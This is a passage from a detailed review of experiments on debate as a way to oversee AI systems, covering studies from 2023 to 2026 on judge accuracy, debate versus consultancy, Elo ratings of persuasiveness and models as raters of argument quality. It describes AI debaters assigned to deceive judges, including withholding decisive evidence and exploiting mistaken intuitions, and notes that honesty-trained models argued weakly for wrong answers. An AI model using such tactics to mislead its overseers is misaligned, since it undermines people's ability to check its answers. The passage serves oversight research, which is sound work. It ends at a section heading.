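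Michael and colleagues asked the right question about argument quality, but they do not publish average answers by side to either question, in the main text or the appendices. The university's archive page for the released data, *Data for "Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts"* (Michael, Rein and Bowman, 2023), has no averages either, only a compressed file to download.

Michael and colleagues did use another item on the form, which asked debaters whether they thought the official answer was correct. Debaters called it a toss-up in 10% of cases and leaned against it or rejected it in another 3%. From these responses, the researchers estimate that even a judge who understood the story perfectly would agree with the official answer only about 92.5% of the time.

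### Debate against consultancy

The researchers ran debates and consultancies, in which the judge hears only one expert. The experts were either people or GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and all of the judges were people.

| Setting | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | New quotation per round, in characters | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 | −0.89 |
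| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 | −1.16 |

Debate beat consultancy by 10 points with human experts (p = 0.04), but the two did not differ significantly with GPT-4. A judge who said 50% and stopped immediately would have scored −1, which is better than the average judge's score in every setting except human debate.

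The 10-point difference is fairly fragile. The researchers added consultancy only in June 2023, four months after data collection began, and the mix of participants changed over that time. The result was barely significant after allowing for differences between judges (p = 0.0487). By the time regular feedback sessions began, participants were well practised at human debates but still learning how to handle consultants, which may have favoured debate. Judges' accuracy also varied a lot. The best two were right in all 36 human debates they judged between them, so some of the other judges' mistakes must have been avoidable.

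Human consultants quoted slightly more of the story per round than the two debaters together, yet judges learned less from the consultants. Michael and colleagues suggest that a consultant must rely on quotations because the judge has no reason to trust anything else. In a debate, a claim gains some credibility if the opponent had the chance to refute it and didn't.

A simpler explanation for at least part of the gap is that a debate judge hears the case for both answers. Researchers have since tried to separate this from the effect of rebuttal by using a stronger baseline called double consultancy, in which the judge reads a separate case for each answer but the two experts never respond to each other. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the researchers who introduced double consultancy found it the strongest of the baselines they tried. The 2023 experiment had no such condition, so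 we can't tell from it how much the exchange between debaters contributed.

### The same question in four settings

To illustrate the differences, Michael and colleagues print four sessions on the question about Pashkov and the Cubans. They picked this example because it made the contrast clear, so it isn't typical. But all four sessions use the same story, which makes it easier to see how each debater used the evidence.

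The wrong answer had real support. When Pashkov arrives to sell the ammunition, he tells the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States," and the dishonest debater in the human debate built the case around this line. The honest debater replied that Pashkov later leaves in a stolen car an invoice he took from the Cubans, and that after their arrest the Cubans complain that "a fat little Russian" has framed them. The judge asked for proof that this meant Pashkov, and the honest debater found a line in which he describes himself as short and fat.

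In the human consultancy, the consultant argued for the wrong answer with the same line about disturbances. The judge was suspicious and asked what someone defending the other answer would cite. The consultant mentioned that the Cubans were caught with weapons, but left out the stolen car and the complaint about being framed. After eleven speeches, the judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence and added that the consultant might be hiding evidence.

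When two copies of GPT-4 debated the question, the dishonest one conceded that Pashkov had framed the Cubans and quoted the line about the invoice. It then argued that this added to the trouble near the United States, although the scene takes place in Stockholm. The judge called the debate circular and ended it 65% sure of the correct answer. In the fourth session, GPT-4 argued for the correct answer as a consultant, and the judge ended 99% sure of it.

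### People lied better than GPT-4

When a human consultant argued for the wrong answer, judges chose it 40% of the time. If honest and dishonest consultancies were about equally common, judges must have been right nearly 90% of the time when the consultant was honest.

The pattern was reversed with GPT-4. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the correct one. Michael and colleagues think that a clumsy lie gave judges a strong clue, whereas a judge who caught no lie could not be sure that GPT-4 was being honest. In the feedback sessions, participants advised each other to ask GPT-4 about the other answer or for a summary of the whole story, because its replies often revealed that it was lying. They also learned to distrust arguments with few or irrelevant quotations.

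Judges' ratings on the feedback form support the same conclusion. Human debaters averaged 2.5 out of 5 for engaging with the opponent's arguments and 2.5 for the quality of their evidence, while GPT-4 averaged 1.6 and 2.2. Both differences were statistically significant, but even the experienced human debaters scored below the middle of the scale. GPT-4 also repeated itself more in debates, where 35% of the text it quoted had already appeared, compared with 3% for people.

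Michael and colleagues conclude from these results that more skilled debaters seem to make debate more reliable and consultancy less so. Replacing GPT-4 with people raised judges' accuracy from 78% to 84% in debate and lowered it from 80% to 74% in consultancy, but neither change was significant on its own. GPT-4 also differed from the student debaters in more than general skill. It was especially bad at defending wrong answers, which the researchers say may partly be a result of its training to be helpful and honest. In his 2024 talk, Michael cited newer experiments with AI debaters in which judges became more accurate as debaters got better at winning.

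The group ran into the same problem when it asked people who couldn't program to judge debates about what a piece of code would output. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* reports that judges were right in all ten consultancies with GPT-4 Turbo and in nine of ten with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Claude refused to help if the prompt hinted at misleading anyone, and on easy questions it sometimes switched to the correct side. The group dropped the project but did not count the pilots as evidence against debate, because judges who see through nearly every dishonest consultant aren't facing the kind of deception debate is meant to counter. By that standard, the 87% figure for GPT-4 in 2023 already suggested that its arguments for wrong answers were too weak for a useful test.

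These models are now long out of date. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports tests on code and logic with 2026 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each judged by a weaker model. Debate beat consultancy by about 14 to 16 points in three of five pairings and made almost no difference in the other two, measured by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to spotting right and wrong answers. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debate raised human judges' accuracy on questions about scientific discoveries from 41% to 58%, while consultancy didn't improve it. Debate's advantage over consultancy therefore extends beyond student debaters and science fiction, though not to every pair of models.

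### Why judges chose the wrong answer

Michael and colleagues went through every human debate and consultancy that the judge got wrong and labelled the causes. One session could have several. These are the main ones:

| Cause | Debates | Consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater didn't present important evidence when needed | 46% | 20% |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater | 38% | 20% |
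| Dishonest debater played on the judge's mistaken intuition | 29% | 24% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Honest debater didn't respond to the other side | 21% | 0% |
| Judge misread the question | 17% | 4% |
| The question or its official answer was faulty | 13% | 4% |
| Honest debater said something false and the opponent exposed it | 8% | 4% |
| Judge stopped right after changing sides | 8% | 4% |
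| Judge couldn't get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | n/a | 52% |

The researchers base most of their argument on the top and bottom rows. In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater omitted useful evidence that was in the story or raised it too late. More skilled debaters would probably make that mistake less often. In 52% of the failed consultancies, a dishonest expert kept the decisive evidence from the judge, and more skilled experts would probably do that more often.

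These percentages are based on few debates. An accuracy of 84% in 154 debates leaves about 24 mistakes, which fits all of the percentages for debates, so 46% is 11 debates. If judges had decided all 11 correctly, accuracy would have been about 92%, close to the estimated ceiling. That is the upper limit on what honest debaters could have achieved by using evidence better, and it assumes that their opponents would not have improved. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that dishonest debaters would probably improve too.

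Many of the failures also had more to do with the judge than with either side's argument. In a third of them, the judge stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides, before anyone could respond to the judge's reasoning. The researchers suggest requiring another round in both situations, or rewarding accuracy more strongly.

How much the honest debater's mistakes matter depends on who is judging. Kenton and colleagues similarly studied 24 debates between AI models that Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, had judged wrongly. They blamed poor arguing by the honest debater in only three. In 11 of the 12 debates on logic puzzles, the judge had made a logical error, often after the honest debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in its opponent's case. Better use of evidence would not have helped much in those debates.

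### The lies nobody tried

The error analysis covers only the opportunities that honest debaters missed. When an honest debater lost, the researchers could search the story for evidence that would have helped. They have no comparable figure for how often dishonest debaters lost because they overlooked a better lie.

Michael and colleagues write that strong dishonest strategies may exist that their debaters failed to find, or that the debaters may have given up too easily. If so, the judges' 84% accuracy is partly a result of mistakes by the dishonest side. Such mistakes are hard to spot in a transcript, because a reader would have to invent a different lie, then guess whether the judge would have believed it and whether the honest debater could have refuted it. The researchers thought the practical solution might be to train AI debaters hard enough that they find these strategies if they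 exist.

At least one dishonest debater gave up. One of the five human debates that the researchers chose at random to print is about the Uxen, a people in *The Princess and the Physicist*. The dishonest debater had to argue that only the royal family was left. The honest debater had already quoted a passage about Uxen maids, and after the opening round the judge was 75% sure of the correct answer. The dishonest debater's only reply was "judge have you considered voting for me because it would make me happy". The judge ended the debate 99% sure of the correct answer. This counts as a success for debate, but it doesn't show whether a dishonest debater who kept arguing could have won.

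### Why these debates helped when the 2022 ones had not

Michael and colleagues offer three explanations for why their result differed from that of Parrish and colleagues. The first is that their own debates had no fixed end. In the 2022 debates, a writer knew that nobody could answer a false claim made in the last round. In the 2023 debates, there could always be another round, so a lie was always risky, and judges had more reason to believe a claim that had survived.

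The second is that judges could ask questions. In the debate about Pashkov, the judge at first missed the honest debater's mention of the weapons and leaned towards the wrong answer. The judge then asked about the arms, the ambulance and the "fat little Russian", and the honest debater explained each of them. A written exchange with no judge involved might have ended without those explanations.

The third concerns what the judge could learn without the debaters. Judges in 2022 could skim or search the story, and may have found that more useful than the arguments. Judges in 2023 saw only the quotations that debaters chose, about 3.5% of the story in an average debate, so they had to rely on the debaters.

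All of this is plausible, but the researchers made all the changes at once and also used different debaters, so their results don't show which change mattered. The two groups' comparisons also differed. Parrish and colleagues compared judges who read both sides' arguments with judges who saw only both sides' quotations, while Michael and colleagues compared two debaters with one. None of Michael and colleagues' judges saw both sides' quotations without arguments, so the extra 10 points could have come largely from the honest debater's choice of quotations, with the arguments adding little. In that case the 2022 and 2023 results would not conflict.

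## Scoring arguments by how often they win: the 2024 tournaments between models

The ratings from 2022 and 2023 depended on what the raters could imagine. Researchers can avoid this by having debaters compete and measuring each debater's win rate, which is how often a judge sides with it. Khan and colleagues did so in 2024 with AI models as debaters, which let them generate many arguments for each answer and compare debaters of very different skill. Their strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo from late 2023, is long out of date, but later work still uses their measures. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), for example, compares debaters by win rate on the same reading test.

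As in 2023, the debates used hard questions from QuALITY, and the judge saw only the debaters' arguments and quotations. Software marked each quotation as verified or unverified. Each debate lasted three rounds, and in each round the debaters wrote at the same time, after some private reasoning.

### Win rate and Elo rating

A debater's win rate is the share of questions on which the judge picks its answer. Khan and colleagues ran each match twice, swapping the debaters' answers so that neither gained from having easier answers to defend, and averaged the two win rates. They call a debater more persuasive than its opponent if its average is above 50%.

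Suppose debater A beats debater B in 76% of debates when A defends the correct answer, and in 36% when A defends the incorrect one. A's average win rate is 56%, so A is more persuasive than B, even though A usually loses when it defends an incorrect answer.

Average win rate needs no answer key, and it is a better target than judge accuracy for improving debaters. Khan and colleagues tried giving the dishonest debater separate instructions with tips on how to deceive. Judge accuracy went up, but usually because the debater admitted that it was defending the wrong answer, which lowers its win rate. The researchers therefore gave both sides the same instructions and tried to improve the win rate.

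To compare debaters that never met, they used Elo ratings, which come from chess. The predicted win rate depends only on the difference between two ratings:

predicted win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

Two debaters with equal ratings should each win half of their debates. A lead of 100 points predicts a win rate of 64%, 200 points predicts 76%, and 400 points predicts 91%. Khan and colleagues chose the ratings that minimised the squared differences between predicted and actual win rates. They assigned a rating of zero to Anthropic's Claude 2.1 when it wrote a single draft of each argument.

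### The correct-side advantage

Because the correct answers are known, researchers can also measure how much defending the correct answer helps a debater. Khan and colleagues rated each debater as two separate players, one that always defends correct answers and one that always defends incorrect ones. The difference between the two ratings is the debater's correct-side advantage.

In the example above, A's 76% win rate when it is right puts its correct-side rating 200 points above B's incorrect-side rating. B wins 64% of debates when A is wrong, which puts B's correct-side rating 100 points above A's incorrect-side rating. The rating advantages that A and B each get from arguing the correct side therefore add up to 300 points, but dividing those points between them requires matches against other debaters.

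### Searching for stronger arguments

Khan and colleagues needed debaters of many skill levels and had two ways to improve a model's arguments without retraining it. In best-of-N sampling, the debater writes N candidate arguments and a second model, the preference model, picks the most persuasive. The preference model was usually GPT-4-Turbo and, like the judge, had no access to the story.

Both debaters write at the same time, so the opponent's real argument isn't available when the preference model scores a candidate argument. The researchers gave the model a placeholder for it: "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong." For each candidate, the model then estimated how likely the debater's answer was to be correct, and the debater used the candidate with the highest estimate.

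In one printed example, the debater argues that the narrator of a story doesn't see a man named Gorb as a hero. Both candidate arguments quote the narrator's suspicions that Gorb is running a con. The preference model's estimate was 99.98% after one and 95.4% after the other, so the debater would use the first. But almost any competent argument looks certain to win against such a weak opponent, and the scores don't show which candidate would do better against a real rebuttal. This is a serious weakness in a search for good lies, because the most tempting lie may also be easy to refute.

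The other method, critique-and-refinement, uses a critic that has read the story. The critic writes several critiques of a draft, a preference model picks the most helpful, and the debater revises the draft. This produced more persuasive arguments than a single draft, but best-of-N worked better with the same number of model calls. Critique also made debaters concede more often, because a critic may point out problems that a debater defending a wrong answer can't fix.

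### Twenty debaters, forty matches

The tournament had 20 debaters, all versions of GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 or Claude 1.3 with different amounts of sampling and critique. Khan and colleagues ran 40 matches over four rounds, pairing debaters with similar records, instead of the 190 matches a full round robin would have taken. Each match covered 291 questions, argued both ways. GPT-4-Turbo judged the debates, and the researchers later had Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judge the same ones.

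These are four of the matches, with the win rate of the debater named first:

| Match | GPT-4-Turbo judging | Claude 2.1 judging | GPT-3.5-Turbo judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, best of 16, against its single drafts | 77.4% | 72.8% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16, against best of 4 | 53.4% | 52.4% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16, against best of 32 | 50.5% | 50.9% | 49.7% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best of 32, against GPT-3.5-Turbo, best of 8 | 81.9% | 74.7% | 69.6% |

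The top row reflects strategic quality as well as persuasiveness. GPT-3.5-Turbo's selected arguments beat its single drafts 77.4% of the time, equivalent to about 214 Elo points, so the single drafts fell well short of the best it could write. GPT-4-Turbo gained much less from extra candidates, and nothing from going beyond 16. Khan and colleagues suspect that their sampling for the 32 candidates was too random. The plateau shows only that this method stopped finding better arguments. The method can't select an argument that the model never writes, and a win rate compares a debater only with the opponents it faced.

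### Judge accuracy with and without debate

To measure accuracy, Khan and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, each using best-of-16, debate each other. They chose 21 human judges from 30 recruits and paid them $35 an hour. They based the choice on how well the recruits agreed with one another and explained their decisions, so that no answer key influenced it. In the main test, the judges made 953 judgments about 47 questions.

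| What the judge had | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and two answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the whole story reached 92.5% accuracy. People judging without any expert scored 60%, but on a separate set of 24 questions, so the 28-point gain from debate is approximate. Human judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and the difference was statistically significant both when they read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could ask questions between rounds (p = 0.048).

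Letting judges question the debaters didn't improve accuracy, which counts against one of the explanations Michael and colleagues gave for their success in 2023. Their suggestion that a debate needs an open-ended length also looks weaker, since these debates always ended after three rounds, with closing statements that nobody could answer. But their debaters were people, who may make better use of a judge's questions than GPT-4-Turbo did.

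Khan and colleagues also read every transcript that had led a human judge to the wrong answer. In 67% of these debates, the honest debater had chosen its quotations poorly, often missing one that clearly proved its answer or disproved its opponent's claim. In 26%, it had not answered its opponent properly. The researchers concluded that the debaters, not the judges, were limiting accuracy. As in 2023, nobody counted the more convincing lies that dishonest debaters could have told.

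Judges who were given the same question each saw a newly generated debate. When the researchers combined up to six judgments per question, weighted by confidence, accuracy rose as high as 98%. They point out that combining judgments could have corrected for careless judges or for honest debaters that argued badly in one debate.

### More persuasive debaters and more persuasive consultants

By almost every measure, each model was more persuasive in debate when it argued for the correct answer, and this advantage tended to be larger for models with higher overall ratings. Khan and colleagues also had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 new questions, and judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. When both sides are the same model, judge accuracy is the win rate of the copy arguing for the correct answer, so it should rise with the model's advantage on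 that side.

In consultancy, by contrast, as N increased, consultants gained more when they argued for the wrong answer than for the right one, and judges became less accurate. Khan and colleagues suggest that training had already made the models good at defending correct answers but poor at defending incorrect ones, so they had more room to improve at the latter.

There are signs of the same imbalance among debaters. When the preference model scored 16 candidate arguments, its scores varied more for the dishonest debater than for the honest one. Choosing the best candidate therefore removed more bad arguments on the dishonest side. Yet honest debaters had a larger advantage in debates between more persuasive models. The obvious explanation is that the dishonest debater's opponent had also become more persuasive, as supporters of debate would hope.

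Another possible explanation is that persuasiveness in this tournament depended partly on finding the right passages and copying them accurately. More persuasive debaters used more and longer verified quotations and fewer invented ones, and the judge was told to distrust anything unverified. If the story contains better passages for the correct answer, a more careful reader will gain more when defending it. The same trend might not hold for arguments that no one can check against a text.

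The trend held with all three model judges and, roughly, with people. Human judges were more accurate with GPT-4-Turbo debaters (rated 141) than with GPT-3.5-Turbo (−60) or a version of Claude 2.1 (79). But their accuracy was about the same with the two weaker debaters, even though the ratings of those two were 139 points apart. Khan and colleagues take this as a sign that people and models find different things persuasive.

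### Quotations, rounds and the choice of judge

In the 2023 study, no judge saw both sides' quotations without the arguments. Khan and colleagues tested that condition with GPT-4-Turbo as debater and judge. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with quotations and arguments, and least accurate with arguments alone. The arguments helped the dishonest side more than the honest side. Khan and colleagues kept them because a debate made only of quotations would be unnatural for people to read.

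This result agrees with the 2022 studies, in which human judges also did slightly better with quotations alone. Most of the gain from 48% to 76% may therefore come from giving each side a reason to find the passages that help it, and little from what the debaters wrote about them. Kenton and colleagues interpret the result similarly and doubt that future systems will always have something like a quotation checker to rely on.

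Model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds of debate, and the weakest, GPT-3.5-Turbo, became much less accurate after that. Khan and colleagues kept three rounds because a debater needs one to make its case, one to criticise its opponent and one to defend itself. In consultancy, more rounds of questioning did improve accuracy.

Newer experiments give mixed evidence on rebuttals. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that removing the rebuttal rounds made no measurable difference on code and logic problems. In their version of debate, one model proposes an answer and a critic decides whether to agree. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), an extra turn helped when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and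 limiting its reply to 50 words, but it made no difference with a normal judge. Those debaters were in training, though, so they could learn to use the extra turn.

The win rates in the table differ more between debaters when the judge is stronger. When Khan and colleagues replaced GPT-4-Turbo as the preference model with a version of GPT-4 that had not been tuned to follow instructions, best-of-N raised the judge's accuracy less. So best-of-N had been selecting partly for arguments that GPT-4-Turbo in particular rates as convincing.

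### Controlling for length and order

A win rate is a poor measure of argument quality if judges reward something else, such as length. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo gave the same models clearly higher ratings when they were told to write 200 or 300 words instead of 100. This bias had made critique-and-refinement hard to evaluate, because revised arguments were often much longer. The researchers then asked debaters for 100 words and rejected drafts shorter than 70 or longer than 150. They gave consultants twice as much space so that judges would read about the same amount in each condition.

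Model judges also favoured answers in a particular position, first or second depending on the model. Khan and colleagues had them judge every debate twice, with the order of the answers and arguments reversed the second time. Human judges showed little of this bias when they read a debate.

With an early version of the judge's instructions, model judges believed invented quotations as readily as verified ones. After the researchers rewrote the instructions, marking one side's quotations as unverified sharply reduced that side's chances of winning. The ratings therefore reflect how persuasive an argument of a particular length is to a judge with particular instructions.

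### Nine tasks beyond the hidden story

Most of these findings come from one reading test. Khan and colleagues had tried others, including a broad test of academic knowledge, with GPT-4 both debating and judging. On nine of ten tests, the judge did worse with a debate than with the best method of answering alone. A weaker judge, Claude 2, didn't benefit from debates between GPT-4 models either.

Kenton and colleagues tested this more thoroughly, with 128 questions from each of nine tests. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, each choosing the best of four candidate arguments. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro itself and three weaker models: Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemma 7B, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

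| Kind of task | Tests | Debate compared with the judge answering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Judge can't see the source text | QuALITY stories, Wikipedia articles, expert explanations of science questions | Better for all judges except Gemma 7B |
| Judge sees everything the debaters see | Academic knowledge, graduate-level science, common misconceptions, school mathematics, formal logic | Better for GPT-3.5, no significant difference for Gemini Pro 1.0, worse for Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro |
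| Question includes images (Gemini 1.5 Pro only) | University-level problems | No significant difference |

Debate beat consultancy on all three kinds of task. Judges did better when they could read the source text themselves than with any debate. Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate clearly helps when the debaters know something the judge doesn't, but they found little or no benefit when the debaters' advantage is in skill.

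There are other possible reasons besides poor arguments. Kenton and colleagues suspect that models learn in training to answer questions directly and have little practice at judging debates. Asking weak judges to reason before deciding had no effect or made them less accurate, perhaps because they followed their own reasoning instead of the debaters' better reasoning. The researchers also examined 12 misjudged debates about common misconceptions. In six of them, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater had interpreted it to suit its answer.

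### A weaker link between persuasiveness and accuracy

Kenton and colleagues also calculated Elo ratings for five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, and Gemini 1.5 Pro with and without best-of-4. These ratings aren't directly comparable with those of Khan and colleagues, because Kenton and colleagues divided rating differences by 500 instead of 400. A 100-point lead predicts a win rate of 61% on their scale and 64% on Khan and colleagues' scale. Kenton and colleagues also used only opening arguments, so their ratings don't measure how well a debater can refute a lie.

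All five debaters did better when arguing for the correct answer, especially on tasks where the judge could see everything. On tasks where a text was hidden from the judge, this advantage and judge accuracy both grew slightly as debaters became more persuasive. On the other tasks there was no clear trend, and judge accuracy barely depended on who was debating. Best-of-4 sampling led judges to rate Gemini 1.5 Pro's arguments higher but did not significantly raise judge accuracy.

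The two studies selected arguments differently, which may explain part of the contrast. Kenton and colleagues had the debater model compare its own four candidates, while Khan and colleagues scored up to 32 with a model that usually matched the judge. But the difference between tasks also appears within Kenton and colleagues' study. They think judges depend more on debaters when they can't see the evidence themselves.

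Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, did find the original trend on another kind of task. They used 100 school mathematics problems, five debaters, some with a calculator, and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They measured how much more the judge believed a model when it argued for the correct answer than when it argued for the wrong one. In debate, this difference grew with the model's persuasiveness. It also grew when the judge read a single argument with no opponent, though not in consultancy, where the judge could ask questions. So on these problems, the trend didn't require an opponent. It may simply be easier for a capable model to write a convincing solution when the answer is right. The experiment was small, and the researchers call it demonstrative.

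### Models trained to be honest

Both 2024 studies used models that their developers had trained to be honest. Such a model may argue weakly for a wrong answer or concede, a problem that Khan and colleagues reduced but could not eliminate. Some of the advantage of arguing for the correct answer therefore probably comes from that training, but nobody has measured how much. Best-of-N doesn't solve the problem of weak arguments for wrong answers, because all N candidates come from the same honesty-trained model. Neither study trained a debater to win, which could change the arguments it writes.

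Wrong answers that a model is told to defend may also differ from those it would give on its own. To examine this, Kenton and colleagues considered only cases where the model argued for the answer it would have given. That answer was right on 88% of questions with a text hidden from the judge, 84% of those where the judge saw everything and 71% of those with images. When it was wrong, judges noticed far more often in debate than when they heard from the model alone, but when it was right, they were somewhat less accurate in debate. A model arguing alone was also harder to catch when defending its own mistakes than when defending assigned wrong answers, probably because models make mistakes on harder questions. An experiment that assigns wrong answers at random may therefore make errors look easier to expose than they are.

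Experiments with newer models haven't settled whether debate helps when the judge can see the whole problem. Elasky and colleagues found that it helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4% in one setting, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.068).

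## Models as raters of argument quality: two studies from 2025

A judge may side with a debater more for the answer than for the argument. Khan and colleagues controlled for this when comparing debaters by having each one defend both answers, but a win rate still doesn't show whether a particular argument was good. People can rate arguments directly, as they did in a 2022 study, but this is slow, and the four raters in that study covered only four stories.

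By 2025, researchers were increasingly using models to rate argument quality. One study from that year compared models' ratings of debate speeches with people's. In another, one model judged debates and a second rated arguments taken from them. The two models favoured opposite sides.

### Speeches rated by fifteen people each

*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models against an unusually large set of human ratings. IBM researchers collected the ratings to evaluate Project Debater, a system that debated against people, and published them in 2021. The test used 631 opening speeches on 76 topics, averaging about 600 words each. Expert debaters delivered 152 of the speeches aloud, and six automatic systems produced the rest. Some systems strung together arguments written by people, while others used GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The speeches varied greatly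 in quality, and one GPT-2 speech on fuel tax makes the meaningless proposal that the state should tax fuels "if the cost of fuel exceeds the cost of fuel".

Fifteen crowd workers read each speech without knowing its source and rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that "This speech is a good opening speech for supporting the topic". The models received nearly the same instructions. Raters can give a high score to a speech they disagree with, because they are judging how well it supports its side.

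A single score still mixes several qualities. Researchers who study argumentation usually separate three, which Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin define in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026). Logical quality is whether the premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient for the conclusion. Rhetorical quality is whether the argument can persuade its audience, which depends partly on clarity and tone. Dialectical quality is whether the argument helps to resolve a disagreement, such as by answering counter-arguments. Sternlicht and colleagues acknowledge that their scores combine relevance, style, factual accuracy and strength of argument. All the speeches were also openings, so the ratings don't measure how well anyone answers an opponent.

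### Agreement on order but not on scores

The human raters agreed with each other only weakly, with a score of 0.24, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The IBM researchers put this down to the task being subjective, because the ratings made sense in other ways. Expert debaters' speeches scored higher on average than the automatic ones, and when the researchers read ten high-scoring and ten low-scoring speeches, the low-scoring ones were off-topic or repetitive, or made no real argument. People also disagree when they only have to pick the more persuasive of two arguments. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), pairs of human raters made the same choice 56% of the time.

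Sternlicht and colleagues first replaced one person in each pair of raters with a model. Some models, including Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B, agreed with the remaining person more closely than the replaced person had, but human agreement was only 0.24, which is easy to exceed.

A better test is whether a model puts the speeches in the same order as the average of fifteen people, since averaging removes much of the individual disagreement. On this measure, 1 means the same order throughout and 0 means no relation. These are some of the results:

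| Model rater | Agreement with the human order |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | 0.65 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 0.59 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.54 |
| o3 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.40 |

The best models were therefore reasonably good at telling better speeches from worse ones. Combining the ratings of the 15 strongest models gave 0.66, no better than GPT-4.1 alone. Combining ratings should have helped if the models' errors were random and independent, so the models probably differed from human opinion in similar ways.

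The scores themselves matched less well. Strong models gave lower scores than people did, especially to speeches by automatic systems. Qwen-2.5-72B gave the experts' speeches about 4 on average, as people did, but gave the GPT-2 speeches about 1.5, almost two points below the human average. Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be more decisive, and point out that averaging several people's ratings smooths out extreme scores. Averaging does this for a single speech, but it can't raise the mean of a whole group of speeches, so it doesn't explain the gap.

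Other researchers found the same pattern in legal reasoning. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), different model raters ranked the tested methods in the same order but scored them differently, and the researchers warn against simply replacing human raters with a model.

In debate experiments, a model's ratings can therefore help show which side argued better, but not by how much. Human raters in 2022 found a small gap between the two sides, and a model that exaggerates differences might have produced a much wider one.

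Ocampo and colleagues tested how well models compare two arguments on one quality at a time. They gave 12 open models nearly 14,000 pairs that crowd workers had already compared. The best model's agreement with the crowd workers was 0.493, again on a scale where 0 is chance. It is hard to say whether this is mediocre, because only one person had compared each pair and nobody knows how often a second person would have agreed with the first.

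### Models preferred a model's speeches

Sternlicht and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches, two per topic, to compare with the experts' 152. As raters, they chose the model from each of five families that had best matched the human order. All five gave GPT-4.1's speeches a higher average score than the experts'. Models tend to rate their own writing higher, and one of the five was a smaller version of GPT-4.1, but the five also included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3.

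No people rated the new speeches, so it is unclear whether they would have agreed with the models' scores. The experts' speeches are transcripts of live talks, while GPT-4.1's have tidy paragraphs, an opening, three arguments and a summary. The researchers found that Llama 3.3, when explaining its scores, more often described GPT-4.1's speeches as clear and coherent. Model raters are known to be swayed by style. Their scores had matched people's on speeches from 2020 or earlier, when clumsy writing and weak argument often went together, but may not match on speeches by modern models, which write fluently even when the argument is poor.

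### Debates on questions with no correct answer

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, asked instead whether a debater's own view affects how well it argues. Lying requires believing that the answer is false, but most debate experiments treat any defense of an incorrect answer as lying. A debater who sincerely believes a wrong answer might defend it as well as its opponent defends the right one. To separate the debater's view from the truth, the researchers used questions that have no official answer.

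The study started with 300 questions, most of them moral dilemmas. In one, a scientist realises that the military will probably use their invention for mass destruction and must decide whether to keep working on it. Another 50 were contested matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity.

The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, all since superseded. The researchers asked each model every question five times, requiring a clear position in at most 50 words, and took its most common answer as its view. They then reworded the questions and dropped each one on which any model changed its answer, which left 145.

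A model that gives the same answer every time doesn't necessarily believe it as a person would, and Carro and colleagues call their method relatively weak. The method does identify questions that the models answer consistently, but it also favours questions where one side is much easier to argue. The questions it kept include whether a judge should take a large bribe and whether a personal trainer should invent certifications. A debater assigned to argue for the bribe would find it difficult whatever it believes.

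In the debates, each model wrote three turns of about 200 words. The instructions forbade them to concede, which avoids the problem Khan and colleagues had with models giving up on a wrong answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, judged every debate. Neither the debaters nor the judge had hidden evidence, so they differed only in ability.

The researchers ran two versions of the debates. In simultaneous debates, neither debater saw the other's argument for the current round before writing its own. Every pair of models argued both sides of every question, and the judge saw each debate in both orders. In sequential debates, the second speaker could read and answer the first speaker's latest argument, and had the last word.

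### Models won more often with their own view

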